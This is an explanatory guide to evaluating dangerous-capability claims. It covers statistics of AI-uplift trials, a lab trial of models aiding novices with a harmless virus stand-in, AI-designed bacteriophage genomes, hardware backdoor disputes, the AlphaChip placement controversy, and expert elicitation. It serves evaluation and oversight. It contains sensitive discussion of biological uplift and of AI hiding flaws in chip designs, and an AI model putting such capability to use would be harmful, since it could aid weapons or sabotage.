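Suppose a trial puts 75 people in each group, and four succeed in the internet group and eight in the model group. That is close to the true doubling. But if the model had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the model about 18% of the time, so the result isn't significant by the usual standard. With four successes in the internet group, the model group would need at least eleven for the result to be significant.

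A trial of this size would detect the doubling only about 23% of the time, using a one-sided exact test with a 5% threshold. The rest of the time, it would find no significant difference even though the model had doubled everyone's chances. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would take about 380 people in each group.

To show that there is no important uplift, researchers need to decide in advance how much uplift would be important and then show that the interval around their result excludes it. If the threshold is a doubling, an interval from 0.9 to 1.2 times the baseline would be reassuring, but one from 0.3 to 3 times would leave the question open, whatever the p-value.

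### Active Site's laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools.

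Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Active Site gave them goals and safety training but no methods. The models had no safety classifiers to block participants' questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

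Hong and colleagues had registered the main measure in advance: success at all three core tasks.

| Result | With models | Internet only | Ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows no benefit, but its interval is very wide. At the upper end, the models would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial was small because its designers expected far more people to succeed, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The more cautious forecasters in a companion survey also expected higher rates, of 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling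 of the odds.

The clearest sign that models helped is in the cell-growing task, which the model group also finished about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a difference that is statistically significant by the usual test. But excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance created by random assignment, and this was one of several comparisons, so the result for all 153 participants is safer to quote.

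The estimate in the last row pools the five tasks. It is more precise than the main result, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished. They estimated an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task of this kind. People with models also got further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones.

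Together, the figures are fairly good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models and weak evidence for a modest one. They aren't evidence that the uplift was zero, so the headline "AI doesn't help novices make viruses" would misstate the statistics. The headline "AI makes novices 40% better at making viruses" would leave out the uncertainty interval and the fact that the trial used a harmless stand-in.

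Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

### Bad advice and better models

Biologists usually attribute such a result to tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from hands-on work and can't easily get from text. The trial only partly supports this explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on such skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. People did badly at a task that involved choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, for which the models often gave them wrong information.

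In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the messages between the participants and the models. They conclude that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that newer models give more accurate advice. In one example, a 2026 model recommends the right materials where a 2025 model recommended the wrong ones.

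A checker should therefore treat the trial's result as one that can go out of date. Participants' lab skills improve only with practice, but a new model can eliminate bad advice as soon as it is released. Even so, a repeat with 2026 models would not necessarily find a large uplift, because participants who get past one obstacle may fail at the next.

The companies have become more worried in their own assessments. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold, for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI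 has treated the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model gave experts meaningful help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgement.

Companies reach these statements by combining tests, expert opinion and caution, and none of them comes from a laboratory trial like Active Site's. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, encouraged the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than May 2026. An old test may still be useful, but evaluators can learn little from it once a model scores close to the maximum.

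### Do these tests make the danger look too small or too large?

People who think trials understate the risk point first to the delay in publishing results. Active Site's participants used mid-2025 models, and the results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already available. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model what a novice can't describe. The rules also forbade homework, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months, use specialised biological software and ask a friend for help.

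The argument from lack of practice is plausible, but the trial gives it little support. People who used the models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells. This comparison is inconclusive, since people who were struggling may have asked more questions, and nobody was randomly assigned to become a skilled user.

A better reason to worry is that the trial excluded trained biologists, and a trial of novices can't measure uplift for experts at any sample size. Trained biologists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, as the LabBench hints also suggest. A small uplift for someone already close to succeeding could be more dangerous than a large one for a beginner who still fails.

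In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, both of which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Active Site also simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so even the nine people who completed all three core tasks hadn't carried out a whole project. Because participants worked with a harmless stand-in, they didn't face the risk of infection, which would slow down or stop many people working with something dangerous.

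Past attacks also suggest that something other than information has held attackers back. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 (about 0.02%) used a biological weapon, with a median of zero deaths. But these attacks happened before anyone had capable AI models, and the figures don't separate people who tried and failed from people who never wanted to try.

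These arguments concern different quantities, so they don't simply cancel out. Free equipment raises the success rate in both groups, which makes the absolute danger look too large but doesn't necessarily change the ratio between the groups. Old models and poor prompting affect only the model group, so they make the uplift look too small. Active Site could therefore have overestimated how many novices could do the work and underestimated how much a current model would help them. A regulator deciding whether a new model needs safeguards cares mainly about the uplift, while someone estimating the chance of an outbreak needs the success rate, the uplift and an estimate of how many people would try.

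To narrow the disagreement, a checker can ask an evaluator for results from people with some training as well as novices, a list of everything the organisers supplied, and the points at which participants gave up. Putting the participants' old questions to each new model, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, would also help. This costs far less than another eight-week trial and shows whether the advice has improved, but not whether anyone could act on it.

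### The bacteriophage genomes

When claims concern AI systems that design biological material, the doubt is about the design rather than the skill of the designer, who may be a trained scientist. The 40,000 poisons predicted in 2022 remained predictions. Samuel King and colleagues went beyond prediction in a September 2025 preprint about new genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The genomes came from an AI model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text.

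The model's template was a virus that can't infect humans and that biologists have studied for ninety years. Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, describes how researchers at the Arc Institute built the most promising designs and saw new virus particles multiply in bacteria. This test is biology's closest equivalent to recovering a secret key, because it shows whether a design works without anyone having to trust the model. A genome that produces no virus has failed, even if its predicted score was high.

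The physical test settles the first statement in this table and leaves the others open.

| Statement | What the experiment adds |
|---|---|
| The model can produce working genomes for this kind of virus | Direct evidence that some of them work |
| The genomes are new in an important sense | Evidence that specialists interpret differently |
| The researchers understand why the designs work | Little, since a design can work for unknown reasons |
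| A novice could do the same | Nothing, because skilled researchers did the work |
| The approach would work for viruses that infect humans | No test |

Settling the dispute about novelty requires expertise in both fields. A machine-learning specialist can check how closely the new genomes resemble sequences in the training data, and a virologist can judge whether the remaining differences matter. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous writer with some academic background in bacteriophages, answers "not really". The writer compares the result to training a language model on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, giving it the opening line and asking for a long poem about an albatross. A similar poem would show that the model had learned that one poem, which is a smaller achievement than being able to write poetry.

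Even if the genomes were entirely new, designing a human pathogen would be much harder, because it would have to infect a person, survive the immune system and spread to someone else, not just multiply in a dish of bacteria. The template virus is also small, with 11 required genes, and exceptionally well studied. A model may do much worse with a larger or less familiar virus. But the experiment doesn't show that the approach would fail with such viruses, and the fact that this one can't infect humans doesn't establish a general limit on what such models could design.

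Nobody should settle that question by building a virus that infects humans. Virologists and machine-learning specialists therefore have to judge it together from harmless evidence, such as how performance differs between well-studied and little-studied bacteriophages. They can disagree about the answer and still agree on precautions. The eukaryote post, for example, rejects the claim that AI has made novel viruses but still asks researchers to stop before something goes wrong.

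## Checking chip claims with physical evidence and fair comparisons

Chips are safer to examine than pathogens, so a checker who has the right chip can look for the danger itself instead of a harmless stand-in. But the right chip can be hard to get. Anyone can copy and run a code-breaking program, but a claim about tampered hardware concerns particular objects, whose owners often have reasons to hide them. Manufacturers also keep their designs secret, so a laboratory that finds an unexpected circuit may have no drawing to compare it with.

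An unexpected circuit can also have an innocent explanation. In *Q&A*, an interview with the hardware security specialist Joe FitzPatrick, Fisher notes that a manufacturer's mistake and a deliberate backdoor can look very similar to an untrained eye. Debugging features add to the confusion because they give engineers the deep access they need to test a chip.

| Explanation | What an inspector may see | What would help to identify it |
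|---|---|---|
| Debugging feature | Undocumented commands that give deep access | Factory test documents, and the same commands in related chips |
| Flaw | Access that the security settings should have blocked | An error that engineers can trace in the design |
| Planted backdoor | Either of the above, or an extra part | A difference between the approved design and the product, or records of who requested the change |

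### The order of checks

1. Obtain a sample, preferably several from the same batch, and a similar part from a trusted source for comparison.
2. Record its custody, including serial numbers and everyone who has held it. Anyone who had a circuit board after it left the factory could have added a part.
3. Have a second laboratory inspect it, with different funding and without knowing which sample is the suspect one. Some inspections destroy the chip, so the first laboratory must leave an intact one.
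4. Test the innocent explanations by asking the manufacturer what the circuit is for and checking whether the answer fits what it does.
5. Judge intent, mostly from documents and intelligence, because a circuit seldom reveals why somebody put it there.

News stories often start with intent, the most dramatic part of the claim. A hardware engineer and an intelligence analyst have to judge together whether a physical oddity in a chip is evidence of somebody's purpose.

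### "The Big Hack"

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published "The Big Hack", by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. They wrote that testers had found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that didn't belong on the motherboards of some servers (quoted on Michael Tsai's blog in *How China Used a Tiny Chip to Infiltrate U.S. Companies*, 2018). The boards came from Supermicro, a Californian company. According to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018), the article alleged that Chinese agents had planted such chips to attack 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon.

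Within hours, Meyer (2018) took the claim further with the headline *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*. In the passage quoted on Tsai's blog, Bloomberg had written only that the Navy used servers from the same supplier, Elemental.

Bloomberg published no chip, so its case depended on what its sources said. SiliconANGLE's *Bloomberg claims China planted spy chips in servers used by Apple* (2018) counted 17 anonymous sources, three of them senior people at Apple. Krebs on Security (2018) noted that six current and former officials contradicted the companies' denials. Bloomberg defended the story by pointing to the number of sources. That deserves some weight, because people in different organisations had little obvious reason to invent the same attack, and officials can't hand a reporter evidence from a secret investigation. But the statement quoted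 in 9to5Mac's *One of Bloomberg’s sources told them Chinese spy chip story* (2018) was that the 17 had confirmed the tampering "and other elements of the attacks", so a reader can't tell how many of them had seen a chip. Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack*, a source-by-source reading of the article, judged that one official had offered only an easy assumption and another nothing of substance.

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the main claims in terms that Krebs thought would be hard to take back. In a statement reprinted by BGR, Apple said its best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident involving an infected driver on a single Supermicro server. A company hiding a breach would also deny it, but vague wording would have been safer than a flat denial because listed companies can face penalties for misleading investors.

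Bloomberg quoted FitzPatrick, one of the few people it named, on what an implant could do in theory. He then told the podcast Risky Business that nearly every technical detail in the article seemed to come from his own conversations with Robertson, as The China Project reported in *Experts doubt Chinese chip-hacking story*. According to AppleInsider, he was surprised that sources had confirmed "100%" of what he had described. If a reporter puts an expert's hypothetical example to a source who knows only that something happened, and the source agrees, the agreement is weak evidence for the details. Goldman would call such a source a non-discriminating reflector. FitzPatrick couldn't know whether this had happened. He also argued that the attack made no sense because attacking through software would be easier. This objection is weaker, since spies may have reasons that an outsider can't see.

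Hardware specialists could judge whether such an attack was possible without examining a board. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* explains that the alleged implant was attached to a component that lets administrators reinstall a server's operating system remotely, so controlling that component would be valuable. Wood (2018), in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, rightly treated "Did it actually happen?" as a separate question, which required a board to answer.

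In *A podcast on Bloomberg's absolutely wild Supermicro story*, Gray and Boileau describe how Gray, the host, briefly thought he had photographic evidence. A source he had known for about 15 years showed him photographs, supposedly from a teardown. The source later withdrew the claims, and Gray published a correction. A record of custody would have protected Gray better than his long acquaintance with the source did.

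In December 2018 Supermicro told customers that an outside firm had tested a sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Supermicro paid for this audit, and even an impartial one could have missed rare tampering. If a laboratory finds nothing on *n* randomly chosen boards, the true share of tampered boards could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean boards would therefore be compatible with tampering on 3% of all boards, and spies who targeted a few customers might have altered far fewer.

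Bloomberg published a longer follow-up in February 2021 with more sources, some of them named, but again did not produce a board. Bruce Schneier had argued in Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if spies had planted chips en masse, a photograph of one would already have appeared. The follow-up made him think he had been wrong. Readers commenting on Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) told him he had been right at first, because there should be thousands of pieces of evidence and nobody had produced any.

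The strength of this argument depends on the size of the alleged attack. Suppose each affected company had a 10% chance of letting a board or a convincing photograph reach the public. With 30 companies, the chance that none would is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With three companies, it is 73%. Secrecy orders could bind many companies at once, which would weaken the argument. Still, the missing board is good evidence against the large attack Bloomberg described and poor evidence against a small one.

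### The ProASIC3 "backdoor"

In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods had the chip they were testing, the Actel ProASIC3. It is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, they reported finding a hidden way to reach that configuration through JTAG, a standard connection for testing hardware. They also recovered the key that unlocked it. The hidden access was built into the silicon, so no software update could remove it.

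An early draft became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and websites claimed that China had put backdoors in American military chips. Skorobogatov denies in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the papers contained this claim. In *China not behind US military chip backdoor*, he told ZDNet Australia that someone on Reddit had made up the Chinese connection and that Actel, an American company, had inserted the backdoor.

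The researchers' own publicity made the mistake easy, though. Skorobogatov's page also contains a letter sent to governments the year before. It begins with British fears about Chinese spy equipment, then describes an American chip "manufactured in China" and reports a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". A hurried reader could easily take "the manufacturer" to mean a Chinese factory. Schneier on Security quoted the passage in a post titled *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). The researchers also asked for more funding in the letter, and SecurityWeek reported that some people were sceptical because the researchers hoped to sell their scanning technology.

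Robert Graham offered a rival explanation in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012). He accepted that the backdoor existed but found no evidence that China had put it there or that anyone meant harm. He wrote that debugging tools often stay in finished products by mistake and that about 20% of home routers have a backdoor of some kind. According to TechSpot's *China not responsible for US "military chip" backdoor*, he also pointed out that an attacker would need physical access to the chip.

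In eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that it disabled the internal test facility in every chip it shipped and that nobody could enter it in a customer's device without the customer's passcode. The company also said it couldn't confirm that the researchers had recovered the key because it lacked their equipment. In Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor in its chips, researchers disagree*, the researchers answered that a public patent described their technique and that Microsemi hadn't told customers about a setting they needed for full protection. Graham, in Errata Security (2012), called the company's reply as dishonest as Skorobogatov. He wrote that Microsemi had ignored the main finding, which was that the researchers had read back a configuration the company had said no mode could reveal.

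Later, by Skorobogatov's account, Microsemi reviewed the findings and confirmed that the functions were the factory test interface. That leaves the separate statements in very different positions:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chip has undocumented functions behind a secret key | Strong: the researchers used them, and by their account the company agreed |
| The customer's passcode keeps attackers out | Disputed |
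| The functions amount to a backdoor | A matter of definition |
| Somebody added them for spying | None |
| A Chinese factory added them | None, and the researchers blame Actel |

The argument about the word "backdoor" mattered less than it seemed, because a customer who believed that nobody could read the configuration had a security problem whatever the functions were for. An independent laboratory with newly bought chips and the researchers' equipment could have settled the dispute about the passcode without guessing at motives.

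### Nvidia's H20

China made a similar allegation against an American company in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and claimed that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, and in August it added that they had no kill switches.

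The lawmakers did propose adding such features, but their proposals are no evidence that an existing chip has them. The ability to build a remote shutdown also doesn't show that Nvidia built one into the H20. By the end of 2025, neither side had published an inspection by an independent laboratory, so the exchange had established very little about the chip itself.

Chinese companies owned large numbers of H20s, so samples were available this time. A Chinese laboratory could have published a description of the behaviour it objected to, detailed enough for a laboratory elsewhere to look for it in another H20. Nvidia was in a harder position, because no inspection can prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function. It could still have let outside engineers compare the design with finished chips. Both sides would also have needed to agree on what counts as a backdoor. An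 American official might see location tracking as a safeguard against smuggling, while a Chinese owner who couldn't switch it off would see it as spying.

### Google's chip-placement paper

Checking a claim that AI designs better chips takes a fair baseline as well as a sample, because the chip may work perfectly well and still be worse than what an older method would have produced. The fullest public dispute about such a baseline doesn't involve a dangerous capability. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), published in Nature, claimed that a Google system could lay out chips in under six hours at least as well as human experts. Machine-learning researchers could judge whether a team had trained such a system properly, but chip designers were needed to judge whether the methods it beat were any good.

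The system, now called AlphaChip, decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memories. It places them one at a time and receives a score called the proxy cost, which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion. Over many attempts it learns to lower that score. Engineers can measure power and speed reliably only after other software completes the layout. The joining step is therefore the inference that a layout with a lower proxy cost will make a better chip.

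Google compared its system with human designers, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that repeatedly moves blocks around and mostly keeps the changes that help. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that Google had used a weak version of annealing, that it had run RePlAce in a way its designers never intended, and that the human designers' skill and effort were unknown. The main results covered only five blocks, whose designs Google kept secret. Markov also objected that Google's paper hadn't disclosed its use of starting positions from commercial software.

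Andrew Kahng, a chip-design professor at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the paper for Nature and praised it in an accompanying article. His group then tried to reproduce the work, rebuilding parts of the method that Google hadn't released, and published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). Human experts usually beat the system, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). On 20 September 2023, Nature warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. It withdrew Kahng's article the next day because he had changed his mind.

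A year later Nature removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) quote a Nature editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting". They argue that Kahng's group didn't test the Google method at all. The system is supposed to practise on other chips first, a step called pre-training, which Kahng's group skipped. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. In one of their own tests, the system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result it reached in six hours with pre-training.

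Kahng's group answered most of these objections with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which they rewrote in 2025.

| | Google's Nature paper | Kahng's group, 2023 | Kahng's group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 Google blocks | None | Google's own pre-trained model, released in 2024 |
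| Programs gathering practice attempts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

On the one modern test design that Google had made public, the group's AlphaChip runs got a better proxy cost than Google's own reference run, which suggests they were using the system properly. They compared the methods on three designs in three technologies, nine cases in all. Annealing had the best proxy cost in six cases and produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases that involved larger designs. The group reports that AlphaChip beat annealing on one timing measure in six cases, but the figures they list show only five.

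The complaint about computing power now looks weak. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial program. The group used fewer processors than Google had, but they let the system train for longer and cite work by Google researchers to argue that using fewer processors slows the system without making it worse.

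The new experiments also tested the joining step. For 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, the group measured how well the proxy cost predicted the finished result, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When two layouts differ, the proxy cost picks the better one with probability (1 + τ)/2. For wire length, τ was 0.40, so the proxy cost picked the better layout 70% of the time. For the timing measure on which AlphaChip beat annealing, τ was 0.09, so it did so about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The test covered only one design and only layouts that already had good scores, a restriction Goldie and colleagues had objected to in the earlier study. The timing measure is also noisy. It varied almost sixfold across nine runs of AlphaChip without pre-training on the same design, so a win in a single case is weak evidence.

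Google's best evidence is harder for outsiders to check. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. They say the company would never risk those chips to defend a paper. Markov suggests that Google may have used the layouts for less critical blocks. Using the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing would have done worse. Goldie and colleagues also describe an internal comparison from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. If the methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and 15 to 1 almost never. The test was well designed, but Google ran it, and software licences prevented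 the company from publishing the comparison.

Everyone involved has a stake in the dispute. Kahng helped write RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues, who were defending their own paper, point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written one of the studies he was assessing. They deny his allegations of misconduct.

The remaining dispute is mainly about whether AlphaChip does better on Google's secret blocks than on public designs, and how much pre-training on similar blocks helps. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025, while Goldie and colleagues say that another team at Google had reproduced the results. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that companies can keep their methods secret and still compare results on public designs. To test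 the secret blocks fairly, a neutral organiser could hold the designs, let each side tune its own method with the same computing budget, and have engineers rank the finished layouts blind.

### Claims that AI can find or hide hardware flaws

Claims that a model can find flaws in chips need a fair baseline and, eventually, a test on a physical chip. Finding a flaw that researchers planted in a public test design is weak evidence, because the design and its flaw may have been in the model's training data. Finding an unknown flaw in a commercial design is much stronger evidence, provided that the manufacturer or a second team confirms it. But a design file can't show whether the flaw would remain after manufacturing or whether an attacker could reach it in a finished product. The model's results should be compared with what engineers find using their existing tools in the same amount of time.

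If the claim is that AI can hide a flaw in a chip design, a simulation of a harmless test design can show whether the change works, but not whether it would escape notice. Testing detection requires experienced inspectors to examine a mix of altered and unaltered designs, without knowing which are which, using the tools they would use at work.

Detection rates can mislead because tampering is presumably rare. In an invented example, a model flags 95% of tampered circuit blocks and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and one block in 10,000 is tampered with. In a million blocks, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and about 20,000 good ones, so only about one flag in 210 would be right. A headline could still call this detection "95% accurate". An editor can check for this problem by asking how many clean blocks the model flagged.

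## Asking experts for probabilities when no test can settle the matter

Safe tests cannot settle some parts of a dangerous capability claim, such as how many criminals would use a new attack, or whether a novice who succeeds with a harmless virus would also succeed with a dangerous one. Officials and companies still have to act on some assumption about these questions. Expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities or quantities from specialists and combine them, at least makes that assumption explicit.

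Experts' probabilities are a record of opinion, and their value depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated person gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them happen. The wording of the question also matters, because people can more easily agree on whether someone has published a working full-strength key by the end of 2028 than on whether AI has made a cipher "unsafe".

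*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) names Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield method and Cooke's classical model as the four most widely used methods. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and how the organiser combines their answers.

### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. It keeps the experts apart and anonymous:

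1. Each expert answers the question alone and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons.
3. Each expert privately revises the answer or keeps it.
4. The facilitator repeats the exchange until the answers settle, then reports the median and the spread.

*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, points out that Delphi's anonymity stops a famous or forceful person from dominating the group. Delphi also has the longest record of testing. Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups beat a simple statistical average of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods. *BARD* (2020),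 which describes software for group reasoning, adds that the favourable evidence comes from short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, and that nobody had tested Delphi on complex reasoning problems, which joining steps often are.

When experts agree at the end of a Delphi exercise, some may still be deferring to others. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". It advises organisers to report who counted as an expert, how they defined consensus, when they had planned to stop and how many people dropped out between rounds.

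When a panel draws on two fields, the facilitator should send back a separate summary for each, because the overall median may not reflect the smaller group's answers. If a panel has twelve biologists and three machine-learning specialists, the median is the eighth-lowest of the fifteen answers. Even if all three machine-learning specialists give higher answers than every biologist, the median will be a biologist's answer, and it will stay the same however much higher their answers are.

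### IDEA

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) procedure. Experts research the question and answer alone, see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and then answer again in private. The organiser combines the second set of answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

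For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the two bounds. For the share of novices who would complete a laboratory task, an expert might answer 2%, 30%, 10% and 70%. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence. The analyst must then convert the ranges to the same confidence level, because a range held with 70% confidence is much less informative than an equally wide one held with 95% confidence.

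The discussion is useful mainly for finding out that people have read the question differently. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the method on questions about natural resources, in which the discussion removed ambiguities and improved the estimates. Pooled answers almost always beat individual ones. That is good evidence for using a group, but it doesn't show that IDEA is more accurate than Delphi.

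IDEA's usual way of combining answers assumes that the experts judge independently, so the combined answer will look too certain if they all relied on the same company report.

### The Sheffield method

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, at the University of Sheffield. In SHELF, the experts work as a group to agree on a single probability distribution, so they have to argue openly with each other.

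Each expert first works out a probability distribution alone. They can name the values that divide the possible range into three or four equally likely parts, or use the roulette method, spreading a fixed number of counters over a row of boxes and putting more where the truth seems likelier. The facilitator then shows everyone the individual distributions and leads a discussion. Finally, the group decides what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing all of it. O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, explains that this imaginary observer is meant to give people with firm opinions a distribution they can all accept.

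SHELF is attractive for a two-field claim because a cryptanalyst and a machine-learning specialist can't produce a joint distribution without discussing how one field's result bears on the other's. In SHELF, a guided group shares information to reach a consensus (Gosling, 2018), so the organiser should also publish the individual distributions in case the agreement hides dissent. There is little public evidence that SHELF gives more accurate answers than rival methods. It is practical, though, because its documentation is meant to let an untrained facilitator run a competent session, and the free software was updated in April 2026.

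### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately. The organiser adds test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For every question, each expert gives three values: one they think the true answer has only a 5% chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

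These values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If N is the number of test questions and s gives the proportions observed, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

counting any empty bin as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds T. Roughly, it is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

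Suppose an expert answers ten test questions and the numbers of true answers in the four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The sum is 0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444, so T is 0.89 and the score is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in some bins. If the counts are instead 4, 1, 1 and 4, the expert's ranges have missed eight times when they should have missed about once. T is then 27.3 and the score is about 0.000005.

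An expert could avoid such surprises by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also measures information, meaning how concentrated the answers are. The analyst calculates Σ p ln(p/r) for each question, where r is the share of the whole plausible range that each bin covers, and averages the results. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains that the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the test questions.

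This table uses invented information scores and no cut-off.

| Where ten true answers fell | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 84% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.5 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

The most precise-sounding expert has almost no influence. An ordinary average would have given that person a third of the say.

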